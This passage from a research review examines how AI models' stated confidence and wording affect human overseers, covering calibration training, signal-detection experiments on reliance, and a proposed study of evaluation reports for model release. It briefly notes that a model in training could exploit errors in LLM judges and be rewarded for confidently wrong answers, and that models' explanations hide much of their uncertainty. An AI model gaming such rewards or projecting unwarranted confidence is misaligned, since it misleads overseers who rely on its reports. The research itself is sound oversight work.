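Under the simpler rule, the model does best by claiming certainty about anything that is more likely right than wrong.

The Brier penalty is not enough on its own, because a model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The developer can prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. The average reward then becomes

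$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model now scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and its true confidence in that answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model scores 0.36 on average when it gives a confidence of 60%, but 0.20 when it gives 100%.

This requires correct answers to train on. Leng and colleagues tried two methods that do without them. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on answers that people had chosen and low ratings on answers that people had rejected. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score for an answer, $r$, during training:

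$$r' = r + 2(r - \bar{r})(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model claims 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it claims 20%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

Both methods improved calibration. When Llama3-8B answered commonsense questions without reasoning, its ECE was 0.173 after ordinary RLHF, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. But neither method raised the AUC above the 0.58 measured after ordinary RLHF, so an overseer would have found it no easier to pick out the wrong answers to these questions.

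The adjusted score also has the same form as the simpler rule in the table, so in principle a model that expects an above-average score does best by claiming full confidence. Both methods use approval as a substitute for truth, so they can also reward high confidence in a wrong answer that raters would find convincing.

### From numbers to wording

Improving a model's calibration does not necessarily improve its wording. DeVilling gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, but words every one as "The answer is X." Its calibration is perfect, but a reader who sees only the sentences gets no warning about the 15 errors.

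Leng and colleagues scored only the numbers, so their results cannot show whether calibration training also changes a model's wording. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that a prompting method for factual calibration made wording less faithful. Training might work differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to wording.

A developer could instead apply the scoring rule to the wording. Suppose readers take "It's Dodoma" to mean 95% and "It's probably Dodoma" to mean 70%. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average Brier penalty is 0.36 for the unhedged answer and 0.25 for the hedged one, so training would favor the hedge. But this requires scoring how certain each sentence sounds. Even the better LLM judges make sizable errors at this, and a model in training might learn to exploit those errors.

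The experiments by Zhou, Leng and Wen and their colleagues measured particular models, and those measurements are now mainly of historical interest. But more recent studies by Liu and colleagues in 2025 and Zhang and colleagues in 2026 still found that models express their confidence unreliably.

Those studies compared finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after each stage, as Leng and colleagues did, and score its wording as well as its numerical confidence ratings.

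## How can an experiment isolate the effect of tone?

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers show people the same content in different wordings, assign the wordings at random, and compare the decisions that follow. Some of the texts have to be correct and others incorrect, and the researchers have to know which are which. Otherwise they can measure how often people accept a text, but not how often people are right to accept it.

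### Keeping the content fixed

Suppose a researcher has 40 answers from a model, 20 of them wrong. She writes three versions of each, such as "It's probably Nouakchott," "It's Nouakchott" and "It's certainly Nouakchott." Each overseer sees every answer once, in a randomly chosen version, and decides whether to accept it, reject it or check it further. Because the version is random, it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right or how much the overseer already trusts the model. Neither factor can therefore explain a systematic difference in how overseers respond to the three versions.

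An experiment has to assign hedges to answers at random rather than rely on the ones models produce on their own, because models hedge more often when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If overseers reject more of the answers that a model hedged on its own, they may be reacting to the hedges or noticing the errors.

Comparing two models has the same problem, since the one that sounds surer may also be more accurate or give better reasons. Differences in length also confound the comparison. When Steyvers and colleagues varied length and stated confidence separately, people trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who compared a long, confident answer with a short, hedged one would therefore attribute part of the effect of length to tone.

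Asking one model to rewrite its own answer can also change the content. Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to mention that it was sure or not sure of an answer about two carts that collide and stick together. In the "sure" version, it wrote that the carts would end up with the same velocity. In the "not sure" version, it wrote that they might move in different directions, which is a bad reason to doubt the answer but still a reason. Readers who trusted that version less may have been responding to the argument rather than the tone. The study's shortest versions avoid this problem because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" give no reasons.

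Researchers can change the tone of a longer text by swapping individual words, which keeps the versions nearly identical. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene. They planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some explanations, so they knew which were flawed even though the moral questions had no certain answers. They randomly assigned each explanation hedged, neutral or confident wording, using words such as "might" or "definitely."

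### Checking the rewording

Park and colleagues confirmed that the versions had nearly the same length and contained the intended hedges and boosters, but these checks do not measure how certain each version sounds to a reader. To measure that, researchers need raters who do not know the study's purpose and take no part in the main experiment. Raters in one group each read only one version of each text and rate how certain the writer sounds. A second group compares the versions and marks any fact, reason or recommendation that appears in only one of them. If the first group's ratings differ as intended and the second group finds no such differences in content, the rewording has probably changed only perceived certainty.

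Researchers can save effort by starting with phrases that people have already rated, such as those in the dataset from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They can also have a language model do the rewriting. Yeh and colleagues prompted their rewriting model to preserve the original meaning and adjust only the tone, but raters still have to confirm that only the tone changed.

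Ratings of how confident a system sounds can also show that a change in wording affected people through its content rather than its tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI system choosing puzzle pieces from a partner's descriptions. People accepted fewer wrong moves when the system's message included a precise description of the chosen piece, but they rated the system as equally confident with or without it, so the extra information must have made the difference.

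In another version, Poelitz and colleagues added hedges, but only to wrong moves. People could therefore use the hedges to find errors, and they became better at it. That design measures how useful well-placed hedges are. To measure the effect of tone alone, an experiment has to vary the wording independently of whether the output is right.

### Willingness to accept and ability to judge

If confident wording makes overseers accept more wrong outputs, they may have become worse at recognizing errors or more willing to accept any output. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations.

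The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is, and that correct outputs give a better impression on average. The impressions vary, so some incorrect outputs seem better than some correct ones. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect outputs, in standard deviations. She accepts any output that seems better than a certain cutoff, and the criterion, $c$, is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. She leans toward accepting when $c$ is negative and toward rejecting when it is positive.

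If $H$ is the share of correct outputs she accepts and $F$ the share of incorrect ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose an overseer accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones when the wording is neutral. The $z$ values are 0.842 and −0.524, so $d'$ is 1.37 and $c$ is −0.16. The table compares this baseline with two possible effects of confident wording.

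| | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Confident wording, criterion shift | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| Confident wording, loss of sensitivity | 65% | 47% | 0.46 | −0.16 |

The false acceptance rate rises to 47% in both cases, so researchers could not distinguish them by testing only incorrect outputs. In the criterion shift, the overseer also accepts more correct outputs, and her ability to distinguish correct from incorrect outputs hardly changes. In the loss of sensitivity, she accepts fewer correct outputs because correct and incorrect ones now look more alike to her. A stricter rule for acceptance would offset the criterion shift, but it would not restore lost sensitivity, which would require her to look at the evidence again.

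Overall accuracy can hide the difference too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave automated overseers the same recommendations with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had reached them. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 with the more detailed accounts, but $d'$ did not fall, because the overseers were rejecting more correct work rather than missing more errors. (Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response, so a negative $c$ in their study means a leaning toward rejection.)

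The same ambiguity affects Park and colleagues' finding that readers report fewer errors when an explanation sounds confident. Readers reported an error in 58% of flawed explanations, averaged across the three types of flaw, and in 15.5% of sound ones. The published rates for the three tones average 46%, so they apparently combine flawed and sound explanations. A lower combined rate could mean that readers missed more flaws, reported fewer errors that weren't there, or both.

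### When a criterion shift does harm

A criterion shift can improve decisions if the overseer was too strict to begin with. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common each kind of case is, on sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. For an overseer who accepts or rejects outputs, it is

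$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P(\text{incorrect})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\text{harm of a false acceptance}}{\text{harm of a false rejection}}\right).$$

If 70% of outputs are correct, and accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is −0.62. Confident wording that moved the overseer from −0.16 to −0.60 would then help her. In every 100 outputs, she would accept about five more wrong ones but reject about seven fewer right ones. If accepting a wrong output is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is 0.18, and the same shift moves her further from it.

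People should change their criterion when a signal is informative, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows for automatic alarms. Participants may therefore reasonably bring the confidence heuristic into a laboratory. When wording is randomized, tone contains no information, so a criterion shift measures how strong the habit is but does not prove that participants were careless.

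### The option to check further

Real overseers can often ask for more evidence instead of accepting or rejecting an output, but the standard formulas for $d'$ and $c$ allow only two responses. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people to judge whether their teammates were human or AI, and counted "not sure" as neither answer. That works less well for oversight, because asking for more evidence is a decision with its own drawbacks. It is better to calculate $d'$ and $c$ twice, first comparing acceptance with the other two responses and then comparing rejection with the other two. The first calculation shows whether confident wording leads overseers to accept outputs when they would otherwise have asked for more evidence.

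If an overseer accepts all ten correct outputs, $H$ is 1 and $z(H)$ is infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, which gives 10.5/11, or about 95%. When many participants accept everything, the estimate of $d'$ depends heavily on this adjustment, so the outputs should be hard enough to judge that most people reject some correct ones and accept some incorrect ones.

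### Other ways to measure influence

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far a reader moves toward the advice. The weight of advice, which Zonca and colleagues call influence, is

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose a reviewer expects a model to succeed in 20% of attacks, reads a report that puts the figure at 5%, and revises her estimate to 8%. She has moved 12 of the 15 percentage points toward the report's figure, so the weight she gave it is 0.8. This measure is sensitive to small changes in influence, but it does not show whether she was right to move. It is also unstable when her first estimate is close to the report's figure. Asking for a first estimate may also weaken the effect of tone, because she has already thought about the question.

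Appropriate reliance measures whether people follow advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, see an AI system's answer with a confidence label, and then revise or keep their own. They counted reliance as appropriate when people ended up right despite wrong advice, or corrected a wrong answer after right advice. When a person and the system agreed from the start, reliance was appropriate if the person became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

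Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of failure. For automation bias, they compared how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. For conservatism bias, they compared how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. Reporting both is more informative than reporting only the rate of appropriate reliance. Someone who becomes more willing to follow all advice will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, so the overall rate depends on how often the researchers made the advice right.

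Confident wording is most likely to reduce sensitivity by shortening the time overseers spend checking. An overseer who stops reading after a firm conclusion may never reach the evidence that contradicts it. Many experiments cannot detect this because they leave participants nothing to check. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers they were judging. In their multiple-choice tests with GPT-3.5, participants' own answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model's. People with so little ability to spot errors on their own have little sensitivity for confident wording to reduce. A better experiment would provide the underlying evidence and record which parts each overseer opened and for how long.

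After each decision, researchers should also ask overseers how sure they are. Someone who accepts a wrong output with 55% confidence might still seek a second opinion, but someone who is 95% sure probably won't. Comparing confidence only among wrongly accepted outputs can mislead, because the wording affects which outputs people accept. A safer method is to ask overseers for the probability that each output is correct, then compare the average for each wording across all incorrect outputs, including those they rejected.

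### Paying for good decisions

Participants who lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer have little reason to look past the wording. One scheme would pay an overseer one point for accepting a correct output, deduct three for accepting an incorrect one, and give nothing for rejecting. Checking would reveal the truth at a cost of 0.2 points, after which she could still accept a correct output for one point. If $p$ is the probability that the output is correct, her average scores are

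$$\text{accept: } 4p - 3, \qquad \text{check: } p - 0.2, \qquad \text{reject: } 0.$$

The reviewer does best to reject an output if its chance of being correct is below 20%, accept it if the chance is above about 93%, and check it otherwise. The researcher can then tell whether confident wording led her to accept an output she should have checked.

The stated probabilities need a separate payment, based on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If the researcher pays for either the decision or the probability, chosen at random afterward, the participant cannot use one to insure against losing on the other. The researcher should also withhold the results until the end, because feedback after every item could reveal that tone is uninformative.

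### People, items and sample size

Some outputs are easier to judge than others, so each output should appear in every wording. Fregosi and colleagues gave everyone the same puzzles and advice in the same order, so each puzzle always came with the same confidence label. They chose puzzles of similar difficulty, but differences between puzzles could still explain some of the differences between labels. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each question in every style about equally often across participants, while each participant saw it only once.

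Showing each participant several wordings makes the comparison more precise, because individual differences largely cancel out, but it also makes the experiment's purpose easier to guess. Giving each participant only one wording, as Park and colleagues did, hides the purpose better but requires more participants.

A regression can estimate both effects of tone while allowing for differences between readers and items:

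$$z\bigl(P(\text{accept})\bigr) = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 t + b_3 x t + u_{\text{reader}} + v_{\text{item}}.$$

Here $x$ is ½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one, and $t$ is 1 for confident wording and 0 for neutral. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for differences in how lenient readers are and how convincing items are. The coefficient $b_3$ is the change in $d'$, and $b_2$ is the change in $c$ with its sign reversed. For the criterion shift in the table, $b_2$ would be 0.44 and $b_3$ about −0.01.

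A change in $d'$ is harder to measure than a change in $c$. If acceptance rates are like those in the example and decisions are independent, a study needs about 85 decisions for each combination of wording and correctness to have an 80% chance of detecting the criterion shift. It needs about 800 per combination to estimate the change in $d'$ to within 0.2. A small study can therefore detect a criterion shift but miss a substantial loss of sensitivity.

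Chen and colleagues analyzed 4,551 judgments, but these covered only 19 restaurant-recommendation tasks, so the researchers grouped the judgments by task when they calculated the uncertainty. Collecting thousands more judgments of the same tasks would not show that the result holds for other kinds of work.

Most of these experiments use members of the public and problems with short, known answers. This makes large samples affordable and scoring easy, but it leaves out much of what might protect a professional from overconfident wording. An experienced reviewer may recognize a weak test, and her employer may require her to read the methods. But deadlines and pressure to approve a product may also make a firm conclusion more tempting to her. The effect of tone on professional reviewers could therefore be larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

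### A proposed experiment on evaluation reports

The same design could test whether the wording of an evaluation report affects a decision to release an AI model. The participants would be people who read these reports at work, such as safety staff at AI companies, auditors and government officials. They would decide whether each of 24 models meets a standard for release, which is that the model writes a working exploit in no more than 5% of attempts.

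The researchers would first test every model thousands of times to learn its true success rate. Suppose 12 models succeed in about 1% of attempts and 12 in about 8%. For each model, they would draw a small test of 20, 40 or 100 attempts from the full record, redrawing until the test contained at most one success. A favorable conclusion would look reasonable in every report but would be wrong for the 12 models with the higher success rate.

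Careful readers could still do better than chance by checking the sample size. A model with an 8% success rate succeeds at most once in about half of 20-attempt tests, but in only about one in 400 tests of 100 attempts. Most of the misleading reports would therefore describe small tests, so readers would have good reason to be suspicious of those.

Each report would contain one set of test results and one of three conclusions:

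- "The model probably meets the standard."
- "The model meets the standard."
- "The model certainly meets the standard."

Everything else would stay the same, including the fictional evaluator's name. Blind raters from the same professions would check the three versions beforehand. Each participant would read eight reports in each wording, four of them on models that meet the standard. The wording assigned to each report would vary across participants, so that every report appeared equally often in all three wordings. A few extra reports with unfavorable conclusions would make participants less suspicious of the favorable ones. A separate group would read the reports without conclusions, which would show how well people can judge from the results alone.

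After reading a report, the participant would release the model, withhold it or order a larger test, under the payment scheme above. She would also state the probability that the model meets the standard. She could open the full test log, and the software would record whether she did. Before starting, she would rate how much she trusts outside evaluators, so that the researchers could see whether tone affects trusting and suspicious readers differently.

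With 200 participants, the experiment would provide 800 decisions for each combination of wording and correctness, but recruiting that many professionals would be difficult. Sixty participants could be enough to detect a criterion shift of the size in the example, but the change in $d'$ would be uncertain by about 0.36 in either direction.

If "certainly" led readers to release more models of both kinds while $d'$ stayed about the same, it would have shifted their criterion. If they also opened the log less often and $d'$ fell, the firm conclusion probably discouraged them from examining the tests. In either case, the readers would have known that no real model depended on their choice. An organization could get closer to ordinary working conditions by including the reports in its regular training for reviewers, provided the reviewers had agreed beforehand to take part in research.

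## Does a confident tone change what people accept?

People trust an AI system's answer more, and are less likely to check it, when it sounds more confident. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public judging short answers to hard questions, and there is little on professional overseers. People also defer to AI systems for reasons unrelated to tone, and some of the most striking results come from experiments that did not vary the wording.

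### Openings without answers

Researchers can isolate tone most completely by showing people how a reply begins and hiding the answer. Zhou and colleagues did this with English speakers, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* extended the task to French, German and Japanese. For each language, the researchers recruited 45 people who also spoke English. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Each question came with the opening of an AI system's reply, and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers could then compare how the same person responded in each language.

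On average, people relied on 65% of the openings that contained boosters. They tended to rely on plain openings even more, so this figure does not show that boosters increase reliance. The effect of tone comes mainly from hedges, which made people more likely to look up the answer.

The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge is weak evidence of doubt. A developer who adjusted a model's hedges for English readers could misjudge how Japanese readers would respond.

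The study combines readers' behavior with the models' errors in a measure called overreliance risk:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{reader relies} \mid \text{booster}) \times P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{booster}).$$

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted openings that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
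| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

Multiplying the reliance figures by the error rates gives a rough estimate. The reliance figures come from geography questions with the answers hidden, and the error rates come from multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The calculation also assumes that readers are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. Readers who know something about the subject would catch some of the errors, so their risk would be lower.

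The measure also gives the risk per boosted answer, so it doesn't account for how often a model uses boosters. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express certainty or doubt, it used boosters in 53% of its German answers and 42% of its English ones. It hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so at most 41% contained boosters. In every 100 answers, readers would therefore rely on about five wrong boosted answers in German, three in English and at most five in Japanese. By this count, Japanese readers no longer look clearly worse off, although they would also rely on more of the wrong answers that were hedged.

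### Tone in complete answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of tone using complete answers, about half of which were wrong. In their second experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was correct. Each answer included a statement that the model was "not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure." The answers came in three lengths, and the shortest contained only that statement and the answer itself.

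Readers' confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure," for all three models. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning the results were over 100 times more likely if wording mattered than if it didn't. This is strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure its size. The comparison also includes the longer explanations, whose reasons sometimes changed along with the tone. Hidden-answer experiments avoid that problem and show an effect in the same direction.

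Longer explanations also increased trust. They had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with nine for the shortest answers. But readers' AUC was close to chance with both the long explanations (0.54) and the shortest answers (0.57). An evaluator who adds a page of explanation to a weak finding may therefore make it more convincing without making it easier to judge.

### What the model knows and what readers believe

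In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 122 other people explanations that the models wrote without instructions about tone. They compared readers' confidence in the answers with each model's internal confidence and found two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

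Readers were much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers' expected calibration error in the GPT-3.5 experiments was about 0.29. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers picked them to cover high and low model confidence about equally. The models answered 50% to 63% of these questions correctly, and a reader used to easier questions would have expected a higher rate.

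That explanation does not account for the discrimination gap, because the researchers compared readers and models on the same questions. These AUCs show that the gap reported earlier for GPT-3.5 also appeared with the other two models.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
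| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Each model had information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but its explanations conveyed little of it. To see whether better wording would help, the researchers reanalyzed the second experiment, in which tone had been unrelated to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments where tone and confidence happened to match, such as when a reader saw "I am not sure" on an answer the model had little confidence in. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models than with the ordinary explanations.

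The method simulates a model whose wording matches its confidence, but no participant used one. Participants also read many answers with a misleading tone, so they had no chance to learn that the wording could be useful. A model that always matched its wording to its confidence might help readers more than the simulation suggests.

However, the matched wording did not improve readers' own answers. After estimating the chance that the model was right on a multiple-choice question, readers chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers had learned which answers to doubt but did not know better ones. An overseer who can look up an answer or order another test could make more use of the same doubts.

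### Confidence labels and changes of mind

Fregosi and colleagues tested whether an AI system's confidence changes people's decisions when they already have their own answer. In their logic-puzzle experiment, a simulated AI system was labeled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. It was right on half of the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

When the label showed high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it, but it rose by only 2 points when the label was misleading. The table shows the results for the two measures of failure, where a value above 1 means that participants made the error more often than they avoided it.

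| Confidence label | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Average usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Participants were more willing to follow advice labelled high confidence, whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with a criterion shift. But each puzzle always came with the same label, so the design can't show that the labels alone were responsible. Participants followed wrong advice least often when the label was medium, though if tone were the only influence, they should have done so when it was low. Some of the wrong answers may have been easier to spot. The order of the puzzles may also have mattered, since the first three never had wrong advice or a misleading label.

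Participants rated the system as more useful when it sounded confident. Ratings differed by 0.61 points on the four-point scale between high and low confidence, but by only 0.12 between suitable and misleading labels. A developer who used users' ratings to choose between two versions of a system could therefore pick the more confident one even if its confidence was less accurate.

### Confidence that readers supply themselves

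A reader's beliefs about a source can also affect how confident it seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices, such as visual judgments, and rated how confident each agent seemed. They rated the AI agents as more confident than the human ones, even when both behaved identically.

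The difference also appeared with general-knowledge questions but was smaller when the agents were identifying emotions. Colombatto and Fleming traced it to what participants already believed about the agents' abilities. A preprint of the work, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, reports that participants' ratings also depended on cues in the agents' behavior, such as how quickly an agent responded.

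These experiments were about choices rather than sentences, but the same thing could happen with text. If it does, an overseer will read "The answer is Nouakchott" as more certain when she thinks an AI system wrote it than when she thinks a colleague did. Her prior trust would then affect both how likely she thinks the answer is to be right and how sure she thinks the writer was. The effect would also change how researchers score decisiveness, because raters might give a sentence a higher score if they know a model wrote it.

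### When any answer is available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to AI advice that is nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any question. Some had access to advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong.

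In the first two experiments, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could request it. The other three experiments also measured accuracy. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
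|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| 3, paid, with reminders | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |
| 4, unpaid, advice shown automatically | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |
| 4, paid, advice shown automatically | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% |

Across the unpaid conditions, AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People who would otherwise have declined to answer gave wrong answers, and some who would have been right changed their minds. In the unpaid part of the third experiment, the advice raised the share of questions answered wrongly from 40% to 87%.

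Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the second and third experiments, they asked for advice on about five of the six questions when unpaid. When paid, they asked slightly less often and answered more accurately. But they still did badly. In the paid part of the third experiment, people with AI advice would have lost an average of 6 cents a question, compared with half a cent for those without it.

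Participants erred mainly by believing the advice too much. In the second experiment, paid participants with AI advice rated their confidence in their answers at 74 out of 100 on average, well above the 50% at which answering pays, but they were right only 17% of the time. Paid participants without advice averaged 38 out of 100 and were right nearly twice as often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't be explained as sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually found AI systems reliable has good reason to prefer their answer to her own guess about a cartoon turtle. The results show how much harm such trust can do on questions chosen to make the model fail, but not how often it does harm in ordinary use. The researchers also tried three newer models, which were often right on most of the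 questions, although all three failed the hardest one.

The experiments also can't show how much of the effect was due to tone, because the researchers did not vary it. People who received advice saw an answer, knew it came from an AI system and read it in the model's own wording. Any of these could have made them less willing to decline. To separate these factors, researchers could give one group the same wrong answers with hedges and tell another group that the answers came from a stranger.

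### Knowing the model's answer

Overseers usually know a model's conclusion before they finish judging its work. If they then give more weight to evidence that supports that conclusion, this is confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 about it for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right for each person.

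Participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, up from 55%, but they would have done better by copying its original answers, which were 75% correct. When the model's answer was wrong, they reached the right one in only 72 of 192 cases. The average probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

That rise is not strong evidence of bias. If a reader gives one of two options a 53% chance and a source that is right 75% of the time then chooses it, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to

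$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.75}{0.53 \times 0.75 + 0.47 \times 0.25} \approx 0.77,$$

which is close to the 81% that participants reached. On average, then, they trusted the model about as much as its record justified. Their difficulty was in telling which of its answers to reject. They moved toward its answer less when it was wrong, but they still moved toward it.

Half the participants first read an argument for each option, both written by the model, which was meant to keep them from considering only one side. They moved less toward the model's answer than the other participants did, and were right more often when the model was wrong. Overall, they were correct 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their stated probabilities were somewhat worse by the Brier score. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning had no detectable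 effect.

Persistent questioning sometimes helped participants reach the right answer after the model had given a wrong one. Participants were right in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. In another 20, the model had changed its answer.

Recchia and colleagues found clearer signs of confirmation bias in a second study, in which people researched GPT-4's long answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Additional research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage. Checking a claim can therefore strengthen an overseer's belief in an error, perhaps because overseers look for pages that support it.

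In a more encouraging earlier study by other researchers, people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that people's own knowledge had probably contributed to the improvement. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That strategy will help less as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that only people can answer.

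### Professionals

None of these experiments tested professionals on their own work. The nearest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who asked participants how well they would expect to do on each topic. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who expected to get more than half the questions right were hardly better than the others at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.600 against 0.579), and the two groups' calibration was almost identical. But expecting to do well on a topic is very different from having professional experience in it.

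The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong programs despite their relevant training, but tone was only one of several things that might have misled them.

Two experimental projects described in 2026 may provide more direct evidence, but neither had reported results. In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) plan to show experts the same AI analysis in more and less fluent language, with the same logical error in each version. This would test whether polished wording makes professionals less likely to notice a flaw. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) propose three experiments that would vary how confident and how detailed AI answers are and record people's physical responses as they read. The published summary does not say whether the participants would be professionals.

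Until such results are available, the best guide is how much an overseer knows about the particular claim. A security specialist reading about a familiar type of attack can check a confident sentence against what she already knows. If the same report also discusses biological weapons, she may be no better able to judge those claims than the volunteers in these experiments, and her colleagues can't tell from her professional standing which parts she was able to judge.

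### Does hedging make people reject correct answers?

Hedging can make people reject correct answers. In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants who had a wrong answer usually kept it when the system offered the right one with low confidence. This is a serious objection to hedging, because a model that hedged more would be less useful to the people who most needed correcting.

Part of the problem was that participants could not tell from the label whether the advice was more likely to be right than their own answer. A person working alone had about a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle, so she should have followed advice that was even 40% likely to be right. "Slightly confident" sounds like a reason to ignore such advice, while a figure of 40% would have let her compare it with her own chances. The medium label did much less harm than the low one, so people do not reject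 all advice that falls short of certainty.

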